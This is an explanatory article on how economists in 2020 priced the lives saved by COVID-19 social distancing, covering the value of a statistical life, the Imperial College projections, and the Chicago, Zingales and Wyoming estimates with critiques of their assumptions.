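# COVID-19 lockdown cost-benefit analyses as a precedent for pricing population-wide mortality risk

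## The value of a statistical life and the pandemic question of March 2020

In 2020 and 2021, a number of economists estimated whether slowing the spread of COVID-19 was worth the cost. Many took the number of deaths projected if nothing changed, subtracted the number expected if people kept apart, and multiplied the difference by the dollar value per life that US government agencies had long used to judge safety rules. The estimated benefits ran to trillions of dollars, with one well-known estimate from the University of Chicago at about $8 trillion. These calculations have since served as a precedent for how much a society should spend to reduce other risks to its whole population, including the risk of human extinction caused by artificial intelligence.

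The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Lisa Robinson, who works on such valuations at Harvard, explains the calculation in The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life*. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay up to $1,000 to remove it. That maximum is called a person's willingness to pay. Together the group would pay $10 million (10,000 × $1,000) to avert one expected death (10,000 × 1/10,000), so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's $1,000 by the 1/10,000 risk gives the same figure.

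The $10 million in this example is the sum of the $1,000 that each of 10,000 people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, and nobody has offered the full amount. Economists call the life "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 10,000 would have died. Robinson treats the $1,000 as the real measurement and the conversion to $10 million as only a convenience.

### Where the $10 million comes from

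Most of the evidence comes from comparing the pay of similar workers who face different risks of dying on the job. On a podcast from his university's Becker Friedman Institute, Michael Greenstone, one of the two economists behind the Chicago estimate, gave the example of two people with the same education, one in oil and gas drilling and one in an office. If the driller faced an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and earned an extra $1,000 for it, the implied VSL would again be $10 million.

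The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its value of a statistical life on 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991. Of these, 21 come from labour markets and five from surveys that asked people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. In 2022 dollars, the estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. EPA (2024) fits a statistical distribution to them and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The agency acknowledges in a footnote that the studies are dated and may reflect outdated preferences. Because the estimates vary so widely, "about $10 million" is better read as a convention supported by evidence than as a measured constant.

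Other US departments use similar values. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $10.9 million for 2019 and $11.6 million for 2020, and growth in prices and incomes has since raised it to $14.2 million for 2025. The health department's central value for 2021 was $11.5 million, with a range of $5.4 million to $17.5 million. *Modeling the potential economic benefits of an oral SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* uses the ends of that range for its low and high cases. For the world as a whole, *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* gives an average of 3.76 million international dollars in 2024. International dollars are adjusted for what money buys in each country.

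The VSL is a narrower measure than its name suggests. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of answers to common questions, says that the agency does not put a dollar value on individual lives and that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA has proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk" because the old one makes people think of a mugger demanding their money or their life. The VSL also does not measure lost earnings. Courts often use lost earnings and medical costs to compensate a bereaved family, but *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* points out that this approach leaves out the loss to the person who died.

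Agencies do not apply the VSL everywhere, and their use of it has recently shrunk. In January 2026 EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026). EPA still recommended using the VSL on its general page about the measure, which was updated later that month.

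### Life-years and benefit-cost analysis

Some analysts think a death at 85 should not be valued the same as a death at 35, so they use the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY). This is the value of one expected year of remaining life, usually calculated by dividing the VSL by remaining life expectancy. With a VSL of $10 million and 40 years of remaining life expectancy, each year is worth $250,000. Preventing the death of someone with ten years left is then valued at $2.5 million instead of $10 million.

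The drop is smaller if analysts discount future years. At a rate of 3% a year, $10 million spread over 40 years comes to about $433,000 per year, so the value for a person with ten years left is about $3.7 million. EPA states that both versions assume that the VSL is only the discounted sum of the values of the remaining years and that every year has the same value. Some empirical studies contradict these assumptions. EPA does not recommend the method, though it has used it to test how sensitive its results are.

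Both measures feed into benefit-cost analysis, which Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *Lives v livelihoods, part 1*, describe as judging a policy by the sum of the monetary equivalents of its outcome. A policy passes if its total gains exceed its total losses, even if it leaves many people worse off. The usual defence, which EPA repeats, is that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. Benefit-cost analysis does not require the winners to do so, and the agency therefore says that the test needs other information alongside it.

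Greenstone made a practical case for using the method in a pandemic. In the spring of 2020, the costs of keeping people apart were on television every few minutes, as falls in the stock market and in output, but the benefits had no dollar figure. In his experience, effects measured in dollars often outweigh those that are not.

### The Imperial College projection

To put a figure on the benefits, economists first needed an estimate of the number of deaths. A widely read one came on 16 March 2020, when a team at Imperial College London published a simulation of the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. The World Economic Forum (2020) named the report as one reason both countries then adopted tougher measures.

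Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, adapted their existing model of pandemic influenza. They placed simulated individuals in households, schools and workplaces, using data on population density, class sizes and commuting distances, and let the infection spread through contact between them. About a third of transmission in the model happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

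Two inputs matter most for the death toll. The team assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average at the start, when nobody was immune, and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They put the share of infected people who die at 0.9%, with an uncertainty range from 0.4% to 1.4%, based on early cases in China. That share rises steeply with age, from 0.002% among children under ten to 9.3% among people over 80.

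With no controls, 81% of both populations would catch the virus. The projected toll was 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Multiplying 330 million Americans by the 81% infection rate and a 0.9% fatality rate among those infected gives about 2.4 million deaths, a little above the team's figure, presumably because the 0.9% was fitted to Britain's older population. The 2.2 million excludes any further deaths from hospitals running out of room, although the team expected demand for critical care beds to peak at more than 30 times the supply.

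Ferguson and colleagues then added policies to the simulation. Mitigation, as they called it, would slow the epidemic without stopping it, by isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. Even if every patient could get treatment, 1.1 to 1.2 million people in the United States would still die. Suppression would reduce the number of new infections per case to below one, so that the epidemic shrank. In the simulation for Britain, combining household quarantine, isolation of cases, distancing by everyone and school closures cut deaths over two years from 510,000 to between 8,700 and 39,000, depending on how early the measures started. Distancing had to be in force for roughly three quarters of that time. The team expected infections to rebound whenever the measures lapsed, and thought a vaccine might be 18 months away or more.

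All of these comparisons start from the 2.2 million deaths, so they depend on what "no controls" means. The figure assumes that the government does nothing and that people carry on exactly as before, going to work and to restaurants while the deaths mount. The team called this "unlikely" in the sentence that introduced the result, and wrote elsewhere in the report that people would very probably change their behaviour without any government mandate. The 2.2 million is therefore not a forecast of how many people would die if governments issued no orders.

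Social distancing is any reduction in contact between people, whether ordered or chosen. A lockdown order is a legal requirement to stay at home or close a business, and is one of several causes of social distancing. In March 2020, the White House advised Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten and to stop eating in restaurants, while New York ordered its restaurants, theatres and casinos to close. People who stayed home because the news frightened them were also social distancing, even though they weren't responding to advice or an order.

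The Imperial team used "social distancing" in a narrower sense, to mean a government policy. In their simulation, this policy cut workplace contacts by 25% and other contacts outside the home and school by 75%, while contacts at home rose by 25%. They reserved "complete lockdown" for a stricter policy that would also stop people going to work.

The report acknowledged that suppression carried "enormous social and economic costs" and that the decision would not be easy, but it assessed only what was feasible and how it would affect hospitals. Economists took up the question of whether the deaths averted were worth the costs.

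### The shared formula and its four assumptions

The calculation they used has two terms. Call the course of events without the policy the baseline. Then

benefit = (deaths in the baseline − deaths with the policy) × VSL

or, more briefly, benefit = deaths averted × VSL. US agencies had been doing this for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes the same multiplication for rules on drinking water and car rollovers.

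In the Imperial projections, mitigation cuts US deaths from 2.2 million to about 1.15 million, averting about 1.05 million. At a VSL of $10 million, averting those deaths is worth $10.5 trillion, around half of US GDP in 2019. An analyst can also divide a policy's cost by the deaths it averts to find the break-even VSL, at which benefits equal costs. If mitigation cost $4.2 trillion, for example, its break-even VSL would be $4 million, and anyone who accepted a higher VSL should favour it.

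The formula is short because it skips several steps. Written out in full, it begins with individuals. Suppose a policy cuts person *i*'s risk of death by *r*ᵢ, and she would pay *w*ᵢ for that. Her own VSL is *w*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ, so *w*ᵢ = VSLᵢ × *r*ᵢ. The benefit to the whole population is the sum of all the *w*ᵢ. If everyone has the same VSL, it comes outside the sum:

Σ*w*ᵢ = VSL × Σ*r*ᵢ

The sum of the individual reductions in risk, Σ*r*ᵢ, is the expected number of deaths averted. Deriving the last line from the first takes four assumptions.

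1. One price fits all victims. The formula gives the same $10 million for a death at 85 as for a death at 40. EPA's guidance also applies one value whatever a person's age or income, but the evidence behind such values comes mainly from people in work, as *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* notes of the $11 million VSL it adopts.

2. The price holds for large risks. Someone with a VSL of $7 million would pay about $7 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk and $70 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000, to take the illustration in *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?*. The formula continues that straight line as far as it needs to go. EPA regulations typically cut risks by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, whereas 2.2 million deaths among 330 million people is an average risk of 1 in 150. Some later analyses let the price per unit of risk fall as the risk grows.

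3. The policy alone causes the difference in deaths. Every death in the baseline that does not happen goes down to the policy's credit, including any that people would have avoided by staying at home of their own accord. *Are We Better-Off?*, a study of Australia's lockdown, cautions against "do-nothing" baselines on this ground.

4. Individual sums may be added across a population. A dollar that a rich person would pay counts the same as a dollar that a poor person would pay, and it makes no difference to the total who gets the safety and who loses the income. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking Benefit-Cost Analysis for COVID-19* (2020) locates the weakness of the VSL here, in its ethical foundations, which no better estimate of the $10 million would repair.

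## The University of Chicago estimate of $8 trillion in lives saved

Eleven days after the Imperial report came out, University of Chicago economists Greenstone and Nigam (2020) put a dollar value on its projections. *Does Social Distancing Matter?* estimated how many American deaths a few months of moderate distancing would avert, and multiplied them by a VSL that varies with age. The total was $7.94 trillion (rounded to $8 trillion in the paper), or about $60,000 for every US household.

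### The policy and the deaths it averts

The policy had three parts, according to Climate Impact Lab's *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful* (2020). Anyone with symptoms would isolate for seven days, the rest of their household would quarantine voluntarily for 14, and people over 70 would dramatically reduce their social contact. The measures would start in late March 2020 and last three to four months.

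The Imperial team had called this kind of package "mitigation". Schools and businesses stay open, and people under 70 face no restrictions unless someone in their household is ill. The $8 trillion estimate is therefore for measures much milder than a lockdown order. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published the paper, described the scenario as "roughly consistent with current US policy", but New York had already imposed stricter measures.

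Greenstone and Nigam compared deaths with and without these measures up to 1 October. They estimated that distancing would avert 1.13 million deaths by reducing infections and another 630,000 by leaving room in intensive care units. The 630,000 are additional to the Imperial projection of 2.2 million deaths, which left out deaths from a shortage of hospital beds. The sum is 1.76 million, which appears in the paper's abstract as 1.7 million. More than a third of the total depends on how crowded hospitals would have become and how many patients would have died as a result, and in March 2020 there was little American evidence on either.

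More than a million Americans would still die, as in Imperial's own projection for mitigation, and the policy would only delay some deaths. Because distancing leaves fewer people immune, for part of the projection more people die each day with the policy than without it, until the two daily death counts meet around the start of September. The 1.76 million figure is net of those later deaths.

### A different price for each age

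The two economists then divided the averted deaths among nine age brackets, from young children to people of 80 and over, and gave each bracket its own VSL. If *D* is the number of deaths averted in a bracket, the formula becomes

benefit = *D*₁ × VSL₁ + *D*₂ × VSL₂ + … + *D*₉ × VSL₉

David Lever, a researcher at the university's Stigler Center, gave the VSL by age in a summary for the center's website, ProMarket. The VSL peaks at $16.1 million around age 30. It is $15.8 million for people in their thirties, $3.7 million for people in their seventies and $1.5 million for people aged 80 or older. Preventing the death of one person in their thirties therefore adds about as much to the total as preventing the deaths of four people in their seventies or ten people aged 80 or older.

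Economists can't estimate numbers like these from wage data, because few people over 60 are still choosing between safe and dangerous jobs. Greenstone and Nigam instead took the pattern from a 2006 model by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, also of the University of Chicago. In the model, the value of a person's remaining life depends on the income and consumption they can expect at each age. Health acts as a multiplier, since a healthy person gets more out of spending and free time than a sick one. The value of remaining life falls with age because health declines from about 40 and fewer years are left. The $1.5 million figure for people over 80 therefore comes from the model's assumptions about their health and spending, rather than from choices they had made about their own safety.

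The $7.94 trillion estimate for 1.76 million lives saved averages about $4.5 million per life. At the usual flat VSL of $10 million, saving the same lives would be worth $17.6 trillion. A Bloomberg column of 26 March used that method with the rounded figure of 1.7 million and reported $17 trillion "under standard assumptions", as the Climate Impact Lab noted. The age adjustment, one of several that economists have proposed, reduces the estimated benefit by more than half.

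The $4.5 million average is about what one would expect from the number of years the victims would otherwise have lived. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, written at Stanford that June, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) compared the Chicago estimate with their own. They put the Chicago value of a year of life at $315,000, so $4.5 million equals a little over 14 years. Using the Imperial death rates and US life tables, they calculated that the average victim had 14.5 years left.

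People over 70 make up two-thirds of the deaths averted but receive less than 40% of the benefits, according to Lever's summary. That is less than $2.7 million per death averted among people over 70, and more than $8 million per death averted among people under 70. Roughly 90% of the benefits go to people aged 50 or older, so at least half of the $8 trillion goes to people in their fifties and sixties, who are at real risk from the virus but still young enough for the model to give them a high VSL. Hall and colleagues' calculation gave a similar result, with the largest contributions coming from people aged 60 to 74.

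Lever conceded that cutting the value of a life by 90% between the ages of 30 and 85 "appears devoid of humanity", but argued that the result is a lower bound. If even a narrow measure of what life is worth justifies a large fall in economic activity, the case for accepting it is strong, but a result in the other direction wouldn't prove that the lives should be lost. This is a fair point about what the VSL leaves out, but it doesn't help if the estimate of deaths averted is too high.

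### Gross benefits and missing costs

Greenstone and Nigam knew of no comprehensive estimates of the costs of distancing and wrote that their paper "cannot go further than developing an estimate of the gross benefits", so it does not show whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Morris (2020) quoted this passage in the *Fortune* article *Social distancing creates $8 trillion in economic benefits, study says*, but also wrote that distancing could "save the country $8 trillion".

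Most of the $8 trillion is not income, although the second phrase makes it sound like income that the country would otherwise lose. The Becker Friedman Institute explained that the benefits run to trillions because they include everything people value about being alive, such as leisure and time with friends and family, of which earnings are only a part. The estimate is more than a third of US GDP, but distancing would not have raised GDP by that much and might well have lowered it.

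Judging whether the three measures were worthwhile would also require an estimate of their cost over the same months. If they had cost $2 trillion, for example, they would have broken even at an average value of about $1.1 million per life saved. The costs and benefits must also be measured against the same baseline. Some people would have kept their distance without the policy, and an analysis that doesn't count the deaths this prevented as a benefit of the policy shouldn't count the business restaurants lost as a result as a cost.

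The paper tests how much the result depends on the epidemic being as bad as Imperial projected. With a peak in daily death rates 60% lower, the benefits came to $3.6 trillion. That would still cover most costs that anyone was likely to assign to such mild measures, but changing one input had reduced the headline figure by more than half.

They considered $7.9 trillion likely to be an underestimate because of what they had left out:

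- Distancing reduces uncertainty about how deadly the epidemic will be, and people would presumably pay something for that.
- It prevents illness as well as death.
- It leaves hospitals better able to treat patients who have other conditions.

Leaving out non-fatal illness could omit a large part of the harm. Hall and colleagues estimated that even if half of all infections caused no symptoms, about 49 people would fall ill and survive for each one who died. They thought the total harm from these illnesses could conceivably be of the same order as the harm from the deaths. They were less sure which way the effect on other medical care would go. People might put off check-ups and suffer worse mental health while keeping apart, though fewer would die in traffic accidents. The economist Jonathan Colmer agreed that such estimates were probably too low, but he thought the size of the error was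 so uncertain that he questioned how much conventional valuation could help in such a crisis.

Including the three items on the paper's list would raise the total, while correcting the do-nothing baseline and the constant price for large risks would lower it. Whether $7.9 trillion is too low overall depends on the relative size of these errors, which the paper does not estimate.

### Zingales's $65 trillion

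Luigi Zingales, another University of Chicago economist, had done a similar multiplication earlier in March. His ProMarket article, *Captured Western Governments Are Failing the Coronavirus Test*, concluded that the US government should be willing to spend up to $65 trillion to avoid the extra deaths from overcrowded hospitals. That is about eight times Greenstone and Nigam's figure.

He assumed that 200 million Americans would be infected, in line with forecasts by Angela Merkel and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that about 5% of them would become critically ill. In China outside Hubei, the province where the epidemic began, 0.9% of infected people had died, or roughly one in five critical patients. Inside Hubei, where hospitals had run out of room, the rate was 4.5%, or nine in ten critical patients. At these rates, 200 million infections would cause 1.8 million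 deaths if hospitals have room and 9 million if they don't, a difference of 7.2 million.

Zingales started from a VSL of $14.5 million and cut it by 37%, to roughly $9 million, because most of the victims would be old. He took the discount from the EPA, although the agency's guidance applies one value at every age. Multiplying 7.2 million deaths by $9 million gives $65 trillion, three times US GDP, and he inferred that the country should be willing to halt production for up to three years.

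His total is eight times Greenstone and Nigam's because he counts about four times as many deaths and values each one at twice as much. The gap is wider for deaths from hospital overcrowding, which make up all of his 7.2 million but only 630,000 in the Chicago paper. He forecasts 1.8 million deaths in an epidemic where hospitals cope, which is below Imperial's 2.2 million.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the 4.5% death rate from Hubei. That rate was deaths as a share of the infections doctors had detected in the first weeks, when they were probably missing many mild ones. Antibody surveys soon gave a better idea of how many people had caught the virus. Hall and colleagues cite death rates based on such surveys of 0.85% for New York City and 1.1% for Spain, both places where hospitals came under severe strain that spring. The Hubei figure is at least four times as high as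 these rates.

Even without this evidence, the total should have raised doubts. It comes to nearly $200,000 per person in the US, more than four years of average consumption, and it is hard to see who could have paid it.

Zingales also gave a more cautious estimate of $8.2 trillion, or 38% of GDP. It assumed a third as many infections and half the danger from overcrowding that Hubei suggested. Reproducing it requires halving the whole 4.5% rate to 2.25% and then subtracting the 0.9% who would die anyway. That leaves 1.35% of 67 million people, or 900,000 deaths, at a little over $9 million each. The total is very close to the Chicago paper's $7.94 trillion only by coincidence, since Zingales counts about half as many deaths and values each about twice as highly.

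Hall and colleagues compared the two estimates with their own, $6.1 trillion. They attributed Zingales's $65 trillion to a larger number of deaths and more years lost per victim, 50 against 14.5 in their own work. Zingales's article gives no figure for years lost, so they must have inferred the 50 from his price of $9 million per death. Over 50 years, that price comes to $180,000 per year of life. At the $270,000 per year that Hall and colleagues used, it would cover about 33 years. Either way, he was valuing elderly victims as if they had decades to live.

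They also wrongly attribute the lower number of deaths in Greenstone and Nigam's Chicago paper, 1.7 million against their 2.7 million, to a lower mortality rate. The 1.7 million counts only the deaths that moderate distancing would prevent, and leaves out the million people who would still die under that policy. The 2.7 million counts everyone the epidemic would kill if nobody acted.

| Estimate | Deaths counted | Average value per death | Total |
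|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone and Nigam | 1.76 million | $4.5 million | $7.94 trillion |
| The same deaths at a flat VSL | 1.76 million | $10 million | $17.6 trillion |
| Zingales, main estimate | 7.2 million | $9 million | $65 trillion |
| Zingales, cautious version | 0.9 million | $9.1 million | $8.2 trillion |
| Hall and colleagues, constant price | 2.7 million | $3.9 million | $10.4 trillion |
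| Hall and colleagues, final estimate | 2.7 million | $2.3 million | $6.1 trillion |

The last two rows use the same number of deaths and the same 14.5 years of life lost per victim. In the final estimate, Hall and colleagues add diminishing marginal utility, the assumption that each further dollar given up hurts more than the one before. This lowers their total by more than $4 trillion, from above the Chicago estimate to below it.

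## The University of Wyoming comparison of lives saved with output lost

In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, five economists at the University of Wyoming valued the American lives that distancing would save and subtracted the output that the country would lose over 30 years (Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, 2020). In their main case, the lives were worth $12.4 trillion and the lost output $7.2 trillion, leaving a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. Jason Shogren, one of the five, said in *If 1 life costs $10M, economists say keep the U.S. closed* (Chemnick, 2020) that the team had at first doubted that halting so much of the economy could be worth it.

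### Infections and deaths

The epidemic model is much simpler than Imperial's. It has no households, schools or age groups, and divides the population into three compartments: susceptible people, who can still catch the virus; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. At each step, the number of new infections is proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number of infected people, since each new case requires contact between the two. A fixed share of the infected recover and a smaller share die. The epidemic grows fast at first, then slows as fewer susceptible people remain.

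The team started the model with 4,165 infections, the official US count on 17 March 2020. Each infected person stays infectious for 6.5 days on average and, at the start, infects 2.4 others, the figure Imperial used. Distancing cuts contacts by 38%, a number the team took from research on Australia's response to the 1918 influenza. Each infected person then passes the virus to about 1.5 others (2.4 × 0.62).

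Because a reproduction number of 1.5 is above one, the epidemic still grows, but more slowly. In Imperial's terms, this is mitigation, not suppression. The virus infects 287 million Americans without distancing and 188 million with it, more than half the population in both cases.

The team assumed that 0.5% of infected people die as long as hospitals can cope, and that 1.5% die among cases beyond hospital capacity. They set that capacity at 36 million people infected at once, half the peak of an uncontrolled epidemic. With distancing, infections never reach this limit, so 0.5% of the 188 million people infected die, or 0.94 million. Without distancing, infections go far beyond it and 2.18 million people die. Distancing therefore saves 1.24 million lives, worth $12.4 trillion at a VSL of $10 million.

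Most of these lives depend on the assumption about hospitals. Preventing 99 million infections at a death rate of 0.5% saves about half a million people. The other 740,000 or so, about 60% of the total, survive because distancing keeps hospitals below their limit. In the Chicago estimate that share was just over a third. Thunström and colleagues called the limit a "critical assumption". They chose it first and then checked it against early estimates of hospital beds, which it seemed to fit. If the death rate beyond the limit were below 0.81% instead of 1.5%, or if hospitals could cope with more than 54.6 million infected people at once, distancing would cost more than it was worth. The ordinary death rate matters much less, because preventing the deaths beyond the limit would be enough to justify the policy even if nobody died while hospitals had room.

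### The cost in lost output

The whole calculation fits on one line:

net benefit = VSL × (*D*₁ − *D*₂) − Σ (*Y*₁ₜ − *Y*₂ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are deaths without and with distancing, and *Y*₁ₜ and *Y*₂ₜ are the corresponding GDPs in year *t*. The discount rate *r*, 3% in the main case, gives less weight to dollars lost in later years. The team compared both GDP paths with one in which there was no virus and GDP grew by 1.75% a year. Over 30 years, GDP falls short of that path by $13.7 trillion with distancing and by $6.49 trillion without it. The loss due to distancing is the difference, $7.21 trillion (a table in the paper lists $7.27 trillion).

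The first of the two paths came from a Goldman Sachs forecast of 31 March 2020, which predicted that US GDP would fall by 6.2% that year and then grow by 5.5%, 3.5% and 2.0% in the next three. Eleven days earlier, the bank had expected a fall of 3.8%. The newer forecast included the effects of both the outbreak and distancing.

Nobody had forecast the path without distancing in the same detail, so the team constructed it. For the first year they had a set of projections by the economists McKibbin and Fernando, in which deaths, sick leave and overloaded hospitals cut GDP by anything from 1.5% to 8.4%. They chose 2.0%, close to the bottom, because they thought the larger falls less likely. For later years they had no forecast at all. They assumed that the shortfall without distancing would always be the same fraction of the shortfall with it as in the first year:

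(2.0 + 1.75) / (6.2 + 1.75) = 0.47

A little under half of the $13.7 trillion would have been lost anyway, and distancing accounts for the rest. The result depends heavily on this fraction. By the same rule, the policy would cost about $8.1 trillion if output fell by 1.5% in the first year without distancing, and about $2.1 trillion if it fell by 5%. At 8.4%, the top of the range, distancing would save almost $4 trillion of output as well as the lives.

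The team's choice of 2.0% therefore made distancing look expensive, and they pointed out that a more pessimistic figure would strengthen their result. This partly answers Casey Mulligan, a former chief economist of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, who told Chemnick that the paper seemed to combine worst-case infections with milder assumptions about economic damage. Mulligan was thinking particularly of people who could not work from home. The paper has little information about them because a national total doesn't show who bears the loss.

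A less visible problem is that the cost and benefit estimates rest on different timelines. The team acknowledged that Goldman's forecast implicitly had economic activity picking up again in the summer of 2020, but the benefits require people to keep their distance for as long as the outbreak lasts. Running the model with the inputs above puts the peak of infections under distancing at around the end of July, with roughly 80 million of the 188 million infections still to come. To save 1.24 million lives, Americans would have had to keep their contacts down well into the autumn, but the cost estimate assumes that economic activity was already recovering by then.

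### Why a longer horizon counts against distancing

Under Goldman's growth rates, GDP in 2023 is about 2.5% below where it would have been without the virus. The team assumed that GDP would then grow at its old rate of 1.75% a year, so the gap stays at 2.5%. Distancing accounts for a little over half of the gap, or about 1.3% of GDP every year until the calculation ends.

This permanent gap makes up most of the cost. Roughly a tenth of the discounted loss falls in 2020, the year of the closures, and about four-fifths falls in 2023 or later. If output had fully caught up by 2023, the same method would put the cost of distancing at about $1.5 trillion instead of $7.2 trillion. The team regarded the lasting gap as a cautious assumption, and it does work against their conclusion by raising the estimated cost of distancing. But a forecast that covered only four years is limited evidence for a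 permanent gap.

A lower discount rate or a longer horizon makes distancing look worse in this comparison. All of the lives are saved in the first year, so the $12.4 trillion benefit stays the same whatever the discount rate, but the output losses go on for decades. A lower rate gives the later losses more weight, and a longer horizon adds more of them. In climate policy, by contrast, the spending comes first and the benefits come much later, so people who want stronger action usually argue for a low rate. Shogren (2020), in *COVID-19 Economics*, slides for a talk that October, described discounting here as working "in reverse".

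In the main case, the benefits of distancing exceed its costs at any discount rate, even zero, if the calculation stops after 30 years. At a 3% rate, the benefits no longer exceed the costs once the calculation covers 63 years.

Part of the effect arises because the team kept the VSL at $10 million at every discount rate. That figure counts all the remaining years of life of each person saved by distancing at once, at the start. If the team had instead fixed the value of each year of life, a lower discount rate would also have raised the VSL, and the benefits would have grown along with the costs.

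### Break-even values

Since so many inputs were uncertain, the team calculated how far each one could change, with the others fixed, before the net benefit fell to zero. They did this for the main case and for two variants in which the economy recovered faster or more slowly if the virus spread freely. For the variants, they used either the square of the fraction 0.47 (0.22) or its square root (0.69) for the years after 2020, a choice they admitted was arbitrary.

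| | Main case | Faster recovery without distancing | Slower recovery without distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of distancing | $7.27 trillion | $10.3 trillion | $4.64 trillion |
| Net benefit | $5.16 trillion | $2.11 trillion | $7.78 trillion |
| Break-even VSL | $5.85 million | $8.30 million | $3.75 million |
| Break-even fall in 2020 GDP with distancing | 8.5% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Break-even cut in contacts | 19.6% | 28.0% | 13.4% |
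| Break-even death rate beyond hospital capacity | 0.81% | 1.22% | 0.46% |
| Break-even horizon | 63 years | 38 years | none |
| Break-even discount rate | none | 1.7% | none |

The main case spends $5.85 million per life saved, well below the usual VSL of $10 million. But Thunström and colleagues noted that the Chicago estimate, which gave older people a lower VSL, averaged $4.51 million per life. That is below their break-even value, so distancing would fail the cost-benefit test. The 1.24 million lives saved would be worth $5.6 trillion, $1.6 trillion less than the cost.

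Both teams favoured distancing, but combining the price per life from one with the costs from the other produces a net loss. A higher VSL could reverse this result. Alan Krupnick of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, told Chemnick that people would probably pay more than usual to avoid dying of COVID-19 because they dreaded it so much, and that the data didn't support a lower value for the old. A smaller lasting loss of output could also reverse the result. If the economy had caught up by 2023 and the cost were $1.5 trillion, the break-even VSL would be about $1.2 million, well below the Chicago average.

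The margin for output is also narrow. Distancing fails the cost-benefit test if it cuts 2020 GDP by 8.5% or more. Goldman Sachs had just lowered its GDP forecast by 2.4 percentage points in eleven days, and a second revision of the same size would have brought the projected fall to 8.6%.

The assumption about behaviour has a wider margin for error. If the virus is about as contagious as the team assumed, contacts have to fall by only 19.6%, about half of the assumed 38%, for distancing to break even. With the 38% cut, the policy breaks even at reproduction numbers of 1.33 and 4.46, and its costs exceed its benefits outside that range. When the number is very low, an uncontrolled epidemic kills too few people for the savings to cover the cost, and when it is very high, nearly everybody catches the virus despite the distancing. A number above the range was plausible, since an early paper from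 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put it as high as 5.7. At 5.7, a 38% cut in contacts still leaves each case infecting about 3.5 others, and Thunström and colleagues calculated that contacts would have to fall by around 50% for distancing to break even.

The University of Wyoming researchers concluded that positive net benefits were "not assured". The break-even values support this conclusion and, if anything, understate the uncertainty, because each was calculated with every other input held at its main value. A somewhat lower VSL combined with a somewhat deeper recession would reverse the result, even if neither would do so alone.

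### What the team left out

The paper compares one package of measures with doing nothing. It treats school closures, restaurant closures and cancelled sports seasons together as a single 38% cut in contacts, so the package could have a net benefit of $5.2 trillion even if some of its parts cost more than they were worth. The comparison also can't show that a milder package would have done worse. In a follow-up study, the Wyoming researchers looked for the best timing and intensity, and also counted the thousands of deaths that cleaner air would prevent while people stayed at home. They again found large net benefits compared with an uncontrolled epidemic, Wyo4News reported.

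The "doing nothing" case has the same weakness here as in the Imperial projection. Stephen Newbold, another of the five, explained in *Going the Distance*, an article in a University of Wyoming magazine, that this case assumed people would react to the virus as they do to seasonal flu. Krupnick thought this unrealistic. He told Chemnick that the economy would not restart even if the president gave up on distancing, because "people wouldn't give up on social distancing". If he was right, the policy saved fewer lives and destroyed less output than the paper claims.

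Lost GDP is a poor measure of what people give up, as Shogren acknowledged. It leaves out the months without friends or school, which were a large part of what people lost through distancing. The VSL includes the value of time with other people, so the calculation counts that time as a benefit of survival but not as a loss from distancing. This biases the result in favour of distancing, while the team's cautious assumptions about output bias it the other way. The paper doesn't indicate which effect is larger.

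The team also ignored who gains and who loses, although they expected the poor to suffer the heaviest losses of jobs and health. They assumed that distancing would hold off any second wave until a treatment or vaccine arrived.

Shogren reported that by October confirmed US cases were far below what the model implied. Limited testing could explain part of the difference, since many infections were never confirmed. He also noted in his slides that many of the model's "parameters" are not fixed, because they depend on how people and governments respond. Even so, he said the team would do it the same way again, because the country had needed a number, if only as "a benchmark to throw flowers or darts at".

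The authors were more reserved in *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?*, which Cambridge University Press published in December 2020. They listed effects they had not counted, including lasting illness in people who recovered, the mental strain of isolation, and the harm to children from closed schools. Counting lasting illness would add to the benefits of distancing, while counting the other two would add to its costs. Nobody yet knew how large any of these effects was, and the authors thought a fuller account was "still some ways away".

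### How officials and the press used the result

Every version of the team's main case has GDP falling further with distancing than without it, but the $5.2 trillion was easy to misread as money that distancing would earn for the economy. Cowboy State Daily reported on an early version of the study, which valued the deaths at $21.6 trillion without distancing and $9.4 trillion with it, under the headline *UW Study Says Social Distancing Better For Economy Than No Social Distancing* (2020). Linda Thunström, who led the research, was still correcting the mistake in *Going the Distance*, where she said that the economy would do worse with lockdowns but that the lives saved would make up for it.

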